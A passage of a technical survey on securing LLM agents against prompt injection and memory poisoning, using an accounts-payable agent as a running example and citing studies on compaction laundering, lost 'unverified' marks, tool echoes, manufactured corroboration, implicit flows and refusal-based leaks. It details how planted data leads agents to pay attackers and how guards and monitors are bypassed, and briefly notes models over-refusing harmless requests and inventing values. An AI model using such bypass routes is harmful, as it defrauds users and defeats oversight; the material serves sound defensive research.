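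The tests with damaged labels are more informative. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they understated the risk of 10% of the actions, 11.2% succeeded. Missing labels were safer than wrong ones, because the firewall treats them as unknown. With 20% of the source records missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of the confirmed actions.

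Xu and colleagues also tried keeping the origin in the text of the memory. In one set of tests with Qwen2.5-3B, they asked the model to include readable notes about sources but left the firewall off. Attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for ordinary memories. Filtering the ordinary memories for signs of their origin didn't help, because consolidation had already removed them. The program has to record the origin when it writes the memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) also proves that this is necessary in a formal model.

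### Summaries in place of the user's request

A write-then-read loop can also happen within a single conversation. When the conversation gets too long for the model's context, the program asks a model to summarise the earlier messages and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can launder a tool's output and blur what the user asked for.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the compaction steps of nine coding agents. When the program first flattened the conversation into plain text, a forged approval came out of compaction as a genuine user instruction in 87–100% of cases. This never happened when the program kept each message's author in a separate field.

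*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies how compaction affects a guard called Progent. Progent has a model write a policy based on the latest user message. The policy lists the permitted tools and limits their arguments, and Progent checks every call against it. This works only if the latest user message contains the user's own words.

They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time, the program inserted the summary as a user message, in the position where Progent looks for the user's request. A guard that reads the request from that position would treat the summary as something the user wrote.

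Progent's own integrations avoid some of this risk by writing one policy at the start of a session and keeping it. But in tests with two tasks per session, the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions under a fixed policy. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, which raised the number to 41, and they used this version in their attacks.

In the most telling test, the user gives the agent their landlord's account number and asks what a notice contains. An attacker wrote the notice, which gives a different account number but no instructions to the agent. The program then compacts the conversation, and the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

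| Model that wrote the policy | Attacker's account allowed, policy from the summary | Attacker's account allowed, policy from the user's own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 290 of 320 (91%) | 0 of 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 80 |

The summaries listed the notice's account next to the user's, and the policy writer treated both as coming from the user. A permissive policy doesn't move money by itself, so Fei and colleagues also ran an agent under policies based on the summaries. The agent paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

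When the notice contained a planted instruction, the summarising models marked it as suspicious in all 159 summaries that kept the attacker's account number, and no policy then allowed the rent to be paid into that account. When the notice contained only data, they did so in 30 of 319 such summaries.

Leaving the attacker's account out of the summary is not a reliable fix either. In the banking tests, 78 of the 410 policies that came from such summaries still allowed the payment, mostly because they didn't restrict the recipient. The agent could then find the attacker's account by rereading the original message.

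### What a check on text alone cannot tell apart

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on every method that sees only text, without a separate record of who wrote each part. Let p(genuine) be the probability that the method accepts an account number when the real supplier wrote the notice, and p(forged) the probability when an attacker did. Then:

p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of genuine and forged texts differ. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Each possible text has one probability under the genuine distribution and another under the forged one, and TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between them.

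For example, suppose notices about new bank accounts come in three layouts and differ in no other useful way.

| Layout | Share of genuine notices | Share of forged notices |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 30% |

The distance is:

TV = ½ × (|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2

A check that refuses only layout C accepts 90% of genuine notices and 70% of forged ones. The gap is 20 percentage points, so no text-only check that accepts 90% of genuine notices can accept fewer than 70% of forged ones. If the attacker uses the layouts in the same proportions as the supplier, the gap falls to zero, and any text-only check that accepts 90% of genuine notices also accepts 90% of forged ones.

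This explains why the summarising models could mark planted instructions but not planted data. Genuine notices rarely contain orders addressed to an AI agent, so an instruction stands out, whereas a false account number looks just like a real one. A better prompt or a stronger model can approach the limit but can't exceed it.

Labels help because they add information that isn't in the text. But if a genuine notice and a forged one both arrive by ordinary email, they get the same untrusted label, so the guard can't tell them apart. To accept only the genuine one, the firm has to authenticate its source, for example by asking suppliers to sign their notices or by having a clerk phone the supplier.

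### The witnessed-request gate

The rent example has a simpler solution because the user had already given the right account. The guard only needs to receive the user's words without the summary. Fei and colleagues' gate does this by giving the agent and the guard different inputs.

1. **Tag each message on arrival.** When the user sends a message, the program computes a message authentication code, a short tag that nobody can forge without a secret key. The tag covers the exact text, its origin, the session and the message's number. Outputs from tools that the deployer trusts can get a tag too.
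2. **Copy the tagged messages at compaction.** A trusted part of the program copies every tagged message word for word and adds a further tag for the complete, ordered list. A model may summarise everything else for the agent.
3. **Check the list before writing a policy.** The gate verifies the tags, the order and the number of messages. If everything matches, it passes only the tagged messages to the policy writer. Otherwise, it installs an empty policy that permits no calls.

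The individual tags stop an attacker from inserting a forged message. The tag on the list prevents someone from replaying an old message, such as last month's permission to pay. The count stops an attacker from removing the latest message, in which the user might have cancelled the payment.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate in 40 attacked AgentDojo runs. With the summary in the user's position and no gate, 7 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 9 of the user's tasks. With the gate, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. The agent completed 13 tasks with the summary in the user's position and 19 with the summary presented as a tool result. It completed 27 when the program didn't compact the conversation, so much of the lost work comes from compaction rather than the gate.

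They also tried eight attacks on the gate itself, in 76 transcripts each, and the gate refused the whole list whenever an attack changed the user's messages. A simpler filter, which accepts every user message except those marked as summaries, worked equally well inside a single process. OpenAI uses a similar rule in Codex's reviewer. But when an attacker copied old messages into a file the agent could write to, and the program later loaded them as user messages, Fei and colleagues' version of the filter accepted them.

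The gate can still let an attack through when the user's request is vague. In 5 or 6 of the 40 runs, its policies allowed the attacker's payment because the user hadn't restricted the recipient. Text that the user pastes into a message counts as the user's own, even if it came from an attacker. The agent must not be able to read the keys or reset the counters, so an agent that runs code needs a sandbox.

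The employee's form can give the accounts agent the same protection with less work, as long as the program stores it where the agent can't change it. After compaction, the guard rereads the form and ignores the summary. The guard needs tags only if the form passes through storage that the agent can change, such as a saved session file.

### Losing the word "unverified"

A summary can also keep a claim but drop the fact that nobody has checked it. Suppose a supplier emails a new account number, and the agent notes that a clerk still has to confirm it. If the next summary contains only the new number, a later reader has no reason to wait for the clerk.

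Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how this affects language models that approve or refuse an agent's actions. The test used 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with verified authorisation. In one version, a note marked the authorisation as an unverified claim by a planning agent, while in the other it simply described the action as authorised.

Removing the mark raised approval from 5% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B. Part of the effect may come from losing the claim's source, since the shorter note also left out the planning agent. Some models ignored the mark. Mistral-7B, for example, approved every risky action with or without it.

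Ordinary processing often removes labels, even without an attacker. Hu found that summarisers lost the unverified status in 10–13% of their outputs, while models that compressed notes for long-term memory lost it in 36–90%. In a full pipeline with a summariser, a memory compressor and an approving model, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the approving model.

Better summaries helped only partly. With a summariser that kept the wording about verification 98% of the time, approval of risky actions was still 43–48%. The memory compressor, which ran next, could still drop that wording or separate it from the claim. Where the pipeline had removed the original mark, adding an "unverified" tag at the end of the note lowered approval by 15 to 27 percentage points, but approval was still well above the level with the original mark in place.

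The models judged requests poorly even when the mark was intact. Qwen2.5-14B refused all 16 harmless requests that carried the mark, so it seems to have reacted more to the word than to the risk. Explicit instructions to reject unverified claims worked for some models, but others then refused legitimate requests or kept approving risky ones.

Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim. PACT's tags can already store it in their list of outstanding obligations, which merging never shortens. The supplier's new account number would carry the obligation "clerk must confirm", and so would every note, memory or summary that includes the number. The guard would block payments to that account until the program had recorded the clerk's confirmation, even if the agent wrote in a summary that the account was confirmed.

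## Handling tools that return what they were given

A value can lose its label without being stored. Suppose the accounts agent reads account number 9927 in an invoice and searches the company registry for the supplier that uses it. The registry returns, "No supplier found for account 9927." If the guard marks the whole reply as trusted, a payment to 9927 passes a rule that requires only that the number come from the registry, even though the search found no supplier with that account.

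A tool's name shows which program sent a reply, but not who determined each part of it. One part may come from a protected record and another from the agent's own question. When a tool repeats what it was given, it can therefore make an outsider's text look like the firm's data, or a number the agent invented look like one it found.

### An outsider's text under a trusted name

The simplest defence is FIDES's rule for tool results, which labels each result with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and everything the tool reads. The registry's reply is then untrusted because the number in the query is untrusted, and the rule can be applied without knowing how the tool works internally.

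This rule also affects genuine records. If the agent looks up the invoice's named supplier in the registry and gets account 4410, the rule labels 4410 untrusted, even though no stranger can edit the registry. The label is partly justified, because whoever wrote the invoice chose which approved supplier to pay. The accounts agent's specification avoids the problem because the employee names the supplier.

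A guard can block fewer actions if it labels each field of a tool's output separately. Chinaei tested a contact lookup that returned a trusted name and an email address supplied by an outsider. When the guard checked only that the address had appeared in an earlier tool output, it let the agent write to that address. Checking the field's own label blocked the message. The accounts agent would face the same problem if suppliers could edit their own contact details in the registry.

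Labelling by field requires an accurate description of each tool. Li and colleagues prove that PACE can follow a value through a chain of tools that pass it on, but only if each tool returns the value in a declared position or writes it to a declared resource. It is easy to forget to declare an error message that repeats the query, so any undeclared field should get the joined label.

The arguments need correct labels too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a monitor that sees only tool inputs and outputs can't observe the model's hidden reasoning. Any query the model writes therefore needs the label of the model's whole context.

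### Values the agent made up

Trust labels don't catch invention. If the agent has read only trusted data, an account number that it makes up counts as trusted too.

Models readily invent values when a task requires them. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *PEN-STACK*, asked three models to plan the insertion of genes into human DNA. Each of the 40 tasks required six values that only specialised software can compute. Without tools, the models invented 97–100% of the values, partly because the prompt required them to fill in every field. When the prompt included a warning not to invent anything, two models invented none of the 240 values and the third invented five. With access to the software, no model invented any, although the smallest obtained only 27% of the required values.

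Tools help because they supply facts from outside the model, but some tools are themselves language models. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe a "risk expert" tool that passes the agent's question to a second model. The program then adds the answer to the conversation in the same form as a database record. They call this semantic laundering, in which a poorly supported claim gains credibility by passing through a trusted interface, even though no new information about the world has been added.

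Their remedy is to divide tools into three classes:

- An observer reports on the outside world, as a database query or a sensor does. Its output can count as an observation.
- A computation transforms observations by fixed rules, such as sorting or filtering. Its output can count as well.
- A generator produces new claims, as a language model does. Its output can't count as an observation, however good the model is.

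Romanchuk and Bondar also present a theorem that circular justification is inevitable in common agent designs. It needs three assumptions:

1. The system treats the agent's claims and the tools' outputs as the same kind of thing.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool's class.
3. Claims generated by a model can affect how much standing the system gives to other claims.

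Suppose the agent claims that a payment is safe, and the risk expert, another model, returns the same answer. Under the second assumption that answer is an observation, and under the third it can raise the standing of the original claim, even though it is only another model's claim and adds no outside fact.

The conclusion follows, but it depends mainly on the second assumption. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that semantic laundering disappears if the system identifies generators and excludes their results from its observations. "Inevitable" therefore applies only to systems that don't make this distinction. A second model can also provide real support if it looks something up, because their definition counts a new observation as support.

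They report no experiments, so the argument doesn't show how often agents act on such claims. Hu's tests suggest the problem matters in practice, since approval of risky actions rose sharply when a note lost its "unverified" mark.

The three classes work better for individual fields than for whole tools. The registry is an observer, but the number it repeats from a query isn't an observation. An email search is also an observer, since it accurately reports what a stranger wrote, but the text is still untrusted. The result of a computation should take the status of its inputs, because adding tax to an invented amount produces an invented total.

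A guard therefore has to record both who could have influenced a value and whether anything outside a model supports it. PACT's tags could do this by listing "model" as an origin and forbidding that origin for account numbers. Agent-Sentry (Sequeira and Iqbal) similarly labels a source as unknown, and treats it as adversarial, if it matches neither an actual tool call nor the user's request.

Ali and colleagues enforce the distinction in code. PEN-STACK raises an error if a program uses a generated design as an established claim, and ordinary assignment can't change a result's provenance after a tool has returned it. The protection ends when the result leaves the program as plain data, so a builder has to enforce it again in the program that receives the data. The provenance label also shows only that a number came from a particular tool, not that the tool is accurate.

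### What an exact quotation proves

Some systems make the model quote its evidence. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images using tools such as text recognition, web search and a calculator. For each sentence of its answer, the model names the tool call that supports it and quotes the relevant passage. It also states whether the sentence repeats, condenses or draws an inference from the passage. The instructions for creating the training data require each quotation to match part of the tool's output character for character.

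During reinforcement learning, the model received no reward for an answer if any of its citations failed. The share of answers whose citations all passed rose from 77.5% to 93.6%. Another language model checked the citations, although an ordinary program could compare the strings more reliably.

An exact match proves that the named tool returned those characters in that call. Requiring one stops the agent from citing a call that never happened or a passage that no tool returned, but the match doesn't show where the tool got the characters. The accounts agent could quote "account 9927" exactly from the registry's reply, even though the full reply was that no supplier has that account. TRACER separately checks whether the passage supports the sentence that cites it, which might catch this case, but that check relies on a language model's judgement.

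The quoted text can also be wrong. In TRACER's dataset, 8,463 of the 24,239 direct quotations came from a tool that writes descriptions of images, so about a third of them repeat generated text.

Yu and colleagues add that a valid citation doesn't prove that the model used the evidence. To filter their training data, they removed each cited passage and checked whether the answer or its citations changed. This test gives better evidence of use, but an answer may stay the same even if the model used the passage, because a second tool returned the same fact. A guard should treat a quotation check like other inferred evidence, which can count against a claimed source but never raise a value's trust.

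### Many sources with one origin

An attacker can also manufacture corroboration by planting the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm each other. A false account number might appear in an email, in an attached letter and on a web page made to look like the supplier's. The same thing happens without an attacker when websites copy one another.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on sets of five pages about fictional subjects. In 100 of the sets, the claim on every page ultimately relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous guess. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29–96% of these sets, and the other five did so in 0–5%.

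A second test used the same neutral style for every page and changed only which pages cited which. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims that had a single origin and 93 of 100 that had two independent origins. The figures were 12 and 71 for o3, and 0 and 50 for Claude Opus 4.8. For the other nine models, the two figures differed by at most 11. Claude Haiku 4.5 had accepted only 2% of the weak claims in the first test but accepted 68% of the single-origin claims here. Its low rate in the first test therefore depended on the wording of the source and hardly at all on the citations.

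Some models detected the weak origin but didn't act on it. GPT-4o identified it in 97 of 100 cases when asked directly, but called the claim established in 76 cases when answering from its own written summary. Attaching its verdict to the summary as a separate field reduced the 76 cases to 3.

When four models then received a correct verdict from a stronger model, they accepted none of the 400 weak claims and all 384 well-supported ones. When Jiao and colleagues deliberately used a poor judge, the four models accepted 159 of the 164 weak claims that the judge had wrongly called independent. A generated verdict can therefore be useful even though it isn't an observation, but the models that receive it also repeat its mistakes.

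These scenarios always showed which page cited which. On the open web, copied text often has no citation, so a guard that counts web addresses could easily count one source several times. For a payment, the guard can follow a stricter rule and never treat untrusted sources as equivalent to a trusted one, no matter how many there are.

### Louck's origin-bound authority

Louck builds this rule into a guard for agents with long-term memory in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. The guard has to withstand three laundering routes:

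- Self-summarisation: the agent rewrites an outsider's text as its own note.
- Trusted-tool echo: a trusted tool returns the outsider's text.
- Manufactured corroboration: several untrusted items repeat the same claim.

Louck calls a defence malleable if any sequence of these steps, τ, can make an item x appear more trusted without real consent:

trust(τ(x)) > trust(x)

The guard prevents this by applying origin binding when the agent stores an item. Text from outside can't authorise a consequential action. The agent's own notes can inform an answer, while the user's words and the outputs of trusted tools can support an action.

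Each output inherits the label of its least trusted input. The agent's summaries of outside text therefore stay untrusted, and so does anything a trusted tool returns after receiving untrusted arguments.

An untrusted value can still become usable through what Louck calls elevation, a form of endorsement. Either two independent trusted parties confirm the value, or the user authorises the specific action. When the agent requests a payment to 9927, the guard follows these steps:

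1. It takes the account number from the request.
2. It looks for untrusted items in memory that led to this number. If it finds none, it allows the payment.
3. If it finds some, such as the invoice, it counts the independent trusted parties that confirm the number. Two are enough.
4. Otherwise, it looks for an unused authorisation from the user for this tool, account and amount, and uses it up.
5. If there is no such authorisation, it refuses.

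The registry lists 4410, so it doesn't confirm 9927, and the agent has to ask the employee. Fei and colleagues point out that binding an origin doesn't by itself stop someone from replaying an old message that the user really wrote, which is why the single-use authorisation matters.

Two parties count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. The last condition is easy to miss. If a clerk copies new account numbers from suppliers' emails into the registry, the registry can't independently confirm those emails. A payment system that imports its supplier list from the registry can't either.

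### What the eight-model benchmark found

Louck tested five approaches with eight models from six companies. The content score is based on whether a memory looks trustworthy or has enough agreement behind it. The lineage check follows links between a memory and its sources, and allows the action when the links are inconclusive. The session labels track data within one conversation and treat stored memory as clean.

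| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content score | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage check | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Session labels | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Louck's guard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

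Louck's guard stopped all 192 attacks on each route. The true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.0% per route, at 95% confidence.

The lineage check stopped manufactured corroboration but not the other two routes. With no defence, 74% of the summary attacks and 68% of the echo attacks succeeded. Averaging these with zero for corroboration gives the 47% in the table.

A stricter lineage policy, tested on three models, refused every action whose links were inconclusive, including legitimate ones. It cut the success rate of summary attacks from 78% to zero, but 74% of echo attacks still succeeded. An echo's link to the trusted tool is real, so the guard also has to check what went into the tool.

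The result held in more realistic settings. When agents worked over several turns with tools, 61.7% of attacks succeeded with no defence, and none of 128 succeeded with the guard. On Mem0, a memory system that rewrites what it stores, attack success fell from 50.0% to zero in 96 runs. Elevation mainly helped agents complete their tasks. In a separate test without it, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

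### Where the guarantee stops

Louck wrote the baselines, so the comparison is weaker evidence about competing systems than it appears from the table. The session labels, which stand in for CaMeL and FIDES, ignore where data in memory came from, so they score exactly the same as no defence. But FIDES can keep labels on stored data, and Fan and colleagues' PACT keeps a record of a value's origins when a tool reformats it. Louck agrees that a lineage system with such origin labels would stop echoes, but counts it as a version of the new design.

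The proof covers a small formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. A program checked all 3,270 states the model can reach. Louck extends the result to larger systems by showing that no single step can break the security rule. A program checked this for the small model, and Louck argues by hand that it holds at any size.

Both the proof and the main test assume that every channel has the correct label. The main test also gives the guard the true origin of each memory. In a real agent, the guard must work out which memory a value came from after the model has retyped it. The zeros therefore show that the rule works when its inputs are right, but not how often they would be right in practice.

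A compromised trusted tool is the main remaining risk. Louck tested what happens when such a tool confirms an attacker's value. One compromised party couldn't get an attack through, but two independent ones succeeded 67% of the time. Two in the same administrative domain also succeeded 67% of the time against a guard that simply counted parties, but never against a guard that treated them as one party.

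These tests cover values that came from an untrusted item. If a compromised registry itself supplies a false account number, step 2 finds no untrusted item and allows the payment, so nobody asks for a second confirmation. Read literally, the same step also allows an account number that the agent invented. Louck's labels let the agent's notes inform answers but not authorise actions, yet the published procedure never checks whether a note is being used to authorise an action.

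A builder can close the second gap by requiring a trusted source for the number, as with the constants in CaMeL's plans. For large payments, the guard can also require a second party when the number comes from the registry.

It is uncertain how much extra work this creates, because Louck leaves open how often routine actions have two independent sources, and the user must confirm every untrusted value that lacks them. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) identifies a related gap in research on memory defences, which has not shown how much useful work a defended production system retains on an established benchmark.

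### Nonmalleable information flow

Louck's design draws on *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017), which gives a theory of when a system can safely make exceptions to its labels. The theory combines two conditions, one for declassification and one for endorsement.

Robust declassification means that an attacker can't influence which secrets the system releases. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, illustrate a violation with one line of code:

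p := u × s

Here p is public, s is secret and u is untrusted. While u is zero, p reveals nothing, but an attacker who changes u to 1 can read the secret. The accounts agent could make the same mistake if it had permission to tell a supplier the payment date for any invoice number in the supplier's email. The supplier could enter a competitor's invoice number and learn when the firm pays that competitor.

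Transparent endorsement lets a system raise the trust level of data only if whoever supplied the data could have read it. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of a password checker, which must endorse a visitor's guess before acting on the comparison. If faulty code copies the stored password into the guess, the comparison succeeds even though the visitor doesn't know the password. Under transparent endorsement, the system can't endorse that guess because it contains a secret the visitor couldn't read.

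This is an echo in the other direction, since the checker gets its own secret back. Suppose the accounts department accepts a new account number if the supplier quotes a reference code that the firm has on file. A stranger sends a new account number without the code, and the agent copies the code from the file into the confirmation form. The code is correct, but it doesn't show that the sender is the supplier, because it came from the firm's own file.

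Declassification therefore requires a minimum level of trust, and endorsement requires a maximum level of secrecy. A system that meets both conditions has nonmalleable information flow. The name comes from cryptography, where encryption is called malleable if an attacker can usefully alter a message they can't read. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, Bob might submit Alice's hidden bid plus one.

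The 2017 definition refers to events inside the program, which makes it hard to apply to a system from the outside. Kanniwadi and Myers restate it by comparing attackers. Let A be an attacker who can alter untrusted data using information the attacker can't see, and A′ one who can't do this. The program P is secure if:

for every A there is an A′ such that behaviour(P, A) = behaviour(P, A′)

In other words, the extra power doesn't help the attacker. They give a computer-checked proof that a set of programming rules enforces this in a simple language. The proof doesn't extend to an agent built on a language model, but a reviewer can still ask whether an outsider would gain anything if the agent filled in a value the outsider couldn't see.

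Louck uses the term "transparent endorsement" for a different and sensible rule, under which only a trusted party may vouch for data and nothing in the data itself counts as vouching. The original condition depends on what the supplier of the data could read. Louck's trust labels can't express that condition because they have no secrecy level, so the 2017 proofs don't cover Louck's guard. The guard also has no rule against the agent filling in the reference code.

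### Classifying the accounts agent's tools

A builder can classify the tools one field at a time:

1. List everything the tool can return, including error messages, suggestions and receipts.
2. For each field, find out whether the value comes from a record, from the tool's input or from a model. If it comes from a record, find out who can write to that record.
3. Put a harmless unique marker in each argument and search the replies for it. A match proves that the tool echoes its input. The absence of a match doesn't prove that it never does, because the tool may reword the text.
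4. Give the field the joined labels of the arguments, the context and everything the tool read. Make an exception only for an approved tool that reads a protected record using a trusted search term.
5. Mark the output of any generator as unobserved, and keep the mark when a computation uses that output.
6. Have the guard fetch the most important values itself. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the program around the model reads the relevant facts from the authoritative database, so the model can't satisfy a rule by asserting that a customer has approved something.

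The result for the accounts agent might look like this, with a calculator and a summarising model added to its tools:

| Tool and field | What determines the value | Class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email search: body and attachments | Anyone who writes to the inbox | Observer | Untrusted |
| Registry: account number for the supplier the employee named | A record that only authorised clerks can edit | Observer | Trusted |
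| Registry: account number for a supplier named in an invoice | The same record, but a stranger chose the supplier | Observer | Untrusted |
| Registry: repeated query or error message | The agent's query | Echo | Label of the query and its context |
| Ledger: balance | The firm's accounting records | Observer | Trusted, secret |
| Ledger: payment description | Whoever made the payment | Observer | Untrusted, secret |
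| Notes | Whatever the agent saved | Storage | Label stored with the note |
| Calculator: total | The numbers the agent entered | Computation | Joined labels of the inputs, with any "unobserved" mark |
| Summarising model: summary | A model and the text it read | Generator | Joined labels of its context, marked unobserved |
| Payment tool: transaction number | The bank | Observer | Trusted |
| Payment tool: payee and message on the receipt | The agent's request | Echo | Labels of the original arguments |

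The ledger needs two rows because a customer who pays the firm can write anything in the payment description, but the specification trusts the whole ledger. The receipt also needs two rows, because if the agent copies a message from an invoice into a payment, the bank will later return that message under the bank's name.

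## Tracing information carried by refusals and branches

Labels on fields, notes and arguments follow data as it moves. But an agent can also convey what it has read without copying any of it into a call, by choosing one action over another or by doing nothing.

### Secrets that the agent never copies

Two lines are enough to show the problem:

k := false  
if h then k := true

Suppose a two-line program branches on a secret variable h to make a public variable k equal to h, without ever copying h. A tracker that follows only copying leaves k labelled public, so anyone who reads k learns h. Denning called this an implicit flow in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976).

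The remedy is to copy the label of a branch's condition onto everything the branch assigns. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), turned such rules into a check simple enough for most compilers of the time. The compiler reads both branches before the program runs and rejects this program because a secret condition decides the value of a public variable.

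An agent can do the same thing with a payment. Suppose a supplier asks for early payment, and the accounts agent looks up the firm's bank balance in the ledger. It pays today if the balance is comfortable and on Friday if not. The payment contains an approved account number and the invoice amount, but not the balance. The supplier still learns something about the balance from the day the money arrives.

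No compiler can check this branch, because it is inside the model. The guard can fall back on the cautious rule and treat every call as secret once the agent has read the ledger, but Costa and colleagues rejected a rule this strict because it blocks too much work. The rule also misses information carried by the absence of a call. If the agent decides to wait until Friday, the guard has nothing to label today, but the supplier learns just as much from the missing payment.

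### The branch that doesn't run

*The LLMbda Calculus* identifies the same gap in the interpreter that runs CaMeL's plans, using an example that goes back to J. S. Fenton's work in 1974. In simplified form, with h secret and the other variables public at the start:

t := true  
k := true  
if h then t := false  
if t then k := false

The interpreter raises a variable's label only when it actually runs an assignment inside a branch.

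| | If h is true | If h is false |
|---|---|---|
| After the third line | t is false and secret | t is true and public |
| After the fourth line | k is true and public | k is false and public |

Either way, k ends up equal to h and labelled public. If h records whether a customer's balance exceeds some threshold, a plan that sends an email only when k is true reveals whether it does, and the email passes the label check.

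### Labels that signal by changing

The leak works because the label on t depends on the secret. The label rises in one run and stays the same in the other, so later steps behave differently.

Operating-system researchers ran into this problem in the 2000s. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005) describes a system whose kernel enforces labels on messages between programs. Receiving a message can raise a program's own label. Suppose two helpers normally report to an outsider, and a program uses a secret to choose which one to message. The message raises that helper's label so that it can no longer report, and the outsider learns the secret by seeing which helper stops reporting. Krohn and Tromer argue that Asbestos is inherently open to certain high-bandwidth covert channels, and they prove that Flume, a similar system for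 Linux, doesn't have them.

*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) presents HiStar, a system that makes label changes explicit. A running thread's label changes only when the thread requests it, so an incoming message can't change the label. The builder of an agent with helpers can similarly fix each helper's label when the helper starts and refuse to send it anything more secret than its label allows. Only the sender sees that refusal, and the sender already has the secret.

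Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan's 2009 no-sensitive-upgrade rule deals with the problem inside a program. If the program tries to assign to a public variable in a branch it entered because of a secret condition, the monitor stops the program instead of raising the variable's label. In the four-line example, the monitor stops the run at the third line if h is true and lets it finish normally if h is false. The program can no longer produce a public k that is true, but an observer who can see whether it finished still learns h.

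*The LLMbda Calculus* applies the rule to an agent's conversation. In its example, a program adds a message to a public conversation only if a secret is true, then asks the model a question whose answer depends on that message. The interpreter stops the run when the program tries to add the message. A builder can avoid this by labeling the conversation secret before the branch in every run, so that the label no longer depends on the secret, but everything the model writes afterwards is then labeled secret too.

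The rule also stops programs that would never have leaked anything, such as those that never read the variable again. The encyclopedia article *Information flow (information theory)* describes a looser variant, permissive upgrade, which marks the variable as a possible leak and stops the program only if the variable later affects a public one.

### What CaMeL leaves open

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) lists three indirect leaks in CaMeL: the number of times a loop runs, whether an error occurs, and how long a step takes. Suppose a plan fetches the same public web page once for each of the firm's unpaid invoices. The requests contain nothing secret, but whoever runs the website can count them to learn how many invoices are unpaid.

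CaMeL's STRICT mode adds the label of a condition or loop to what happens inside it. Each request for the page then carries the invoice count's label, which marks it as secret, and a policy can block the request. Tallam and Miller suggest turning this mode on automatically for loops whose length depends on a secret, then either blocking any call that changes something or asking the user to confirm it. They also suggest capping the number of repetitions or combining the requests into one, but they don't test any of these proposals. STRICT mode doesn't hide how long a plan takes, and it adds no labels for a branch that never runs.

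Errors can leak more information when the agent can try again. If a plan fails, CaMeL asks the planning model for a new one, in a loop that runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. If the policy blocks a plan only when some secret condition holds, each attempt reveals one bit, and the loop allows many attempts. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this leak, but *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that the censorship has no formal guarantee.

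*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov helped write, accepts much of this criticism. It acknowledges that multi-CaMeL, its extension of CaMeL, misses the same implicit flows, and the paper leaves the repair to future work. Multi-CaMeL avoids the second leak because it never retries a failed plan.

They also describe a limit that a better interpreter would not remove. A plan might call one helper if a tool returns a certain value and a different helper otherwise. Outside data can't add a third option, but it can determine which of the two runs. They call this branch steering. Noninterference would forbid it, but they don't count it as a violation because their guarantee covers only which paths the plan contains.

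### What a refusal reveals

A refusal also results from a branch, this time in the guard. Suppose a planted instruction leads the accounts agent to request an employee's salary record, and the guard refuses. Chinaei points out that although the agent receives nothing from the record, it may now infer that the record exists and that the firm protects it. If the guard gives a reason, the agent may also learn what kind of record it is. The agent can then mention this in an email that contains no protected data, so the email passes a check on labels. Chinaei calls this causality laundering.

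How much the agent learns from a refusal depends on what the guard checked. If the guard refuses every request for the payroll folder, whether or not the folder contains the named person's record, the refusal reveals only the rule. If the agent gets "access denied" for records that exist and "not found" for those that don't, it can find out whether any person it names has a record. Chinaei describes a version of the attack in which the agent makes many such requests and combines the answers to map what the firm protects. In another version, the agent first passes the answer through a harmless tool, which hides the connection to the refusal.

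### How the Agentic Reference Monitor tracks refusals

Most provenance records cover only calls that succeeded. Chinaei's guard, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), published in April 2026, records refused calls too:

1. When ARM refuses a call, it adds the refusal to its provenance graph, with the tool, the arguments and the reason.
2. It links the refusal to the agent's next call. Chinaei calls the link counterfactual, because the agent might have acted differently without the refusal.
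3. Before any call runs, ARM searches the graph for a path to that call that includes such a link. If it finds one, it refuses the call.

ARM can't determine whether the refusal influenced the next call, so it treats the call as influenced. The search uses fixed rules and no language model, and the whole check took less than a millisecond in Chinaei's tests.

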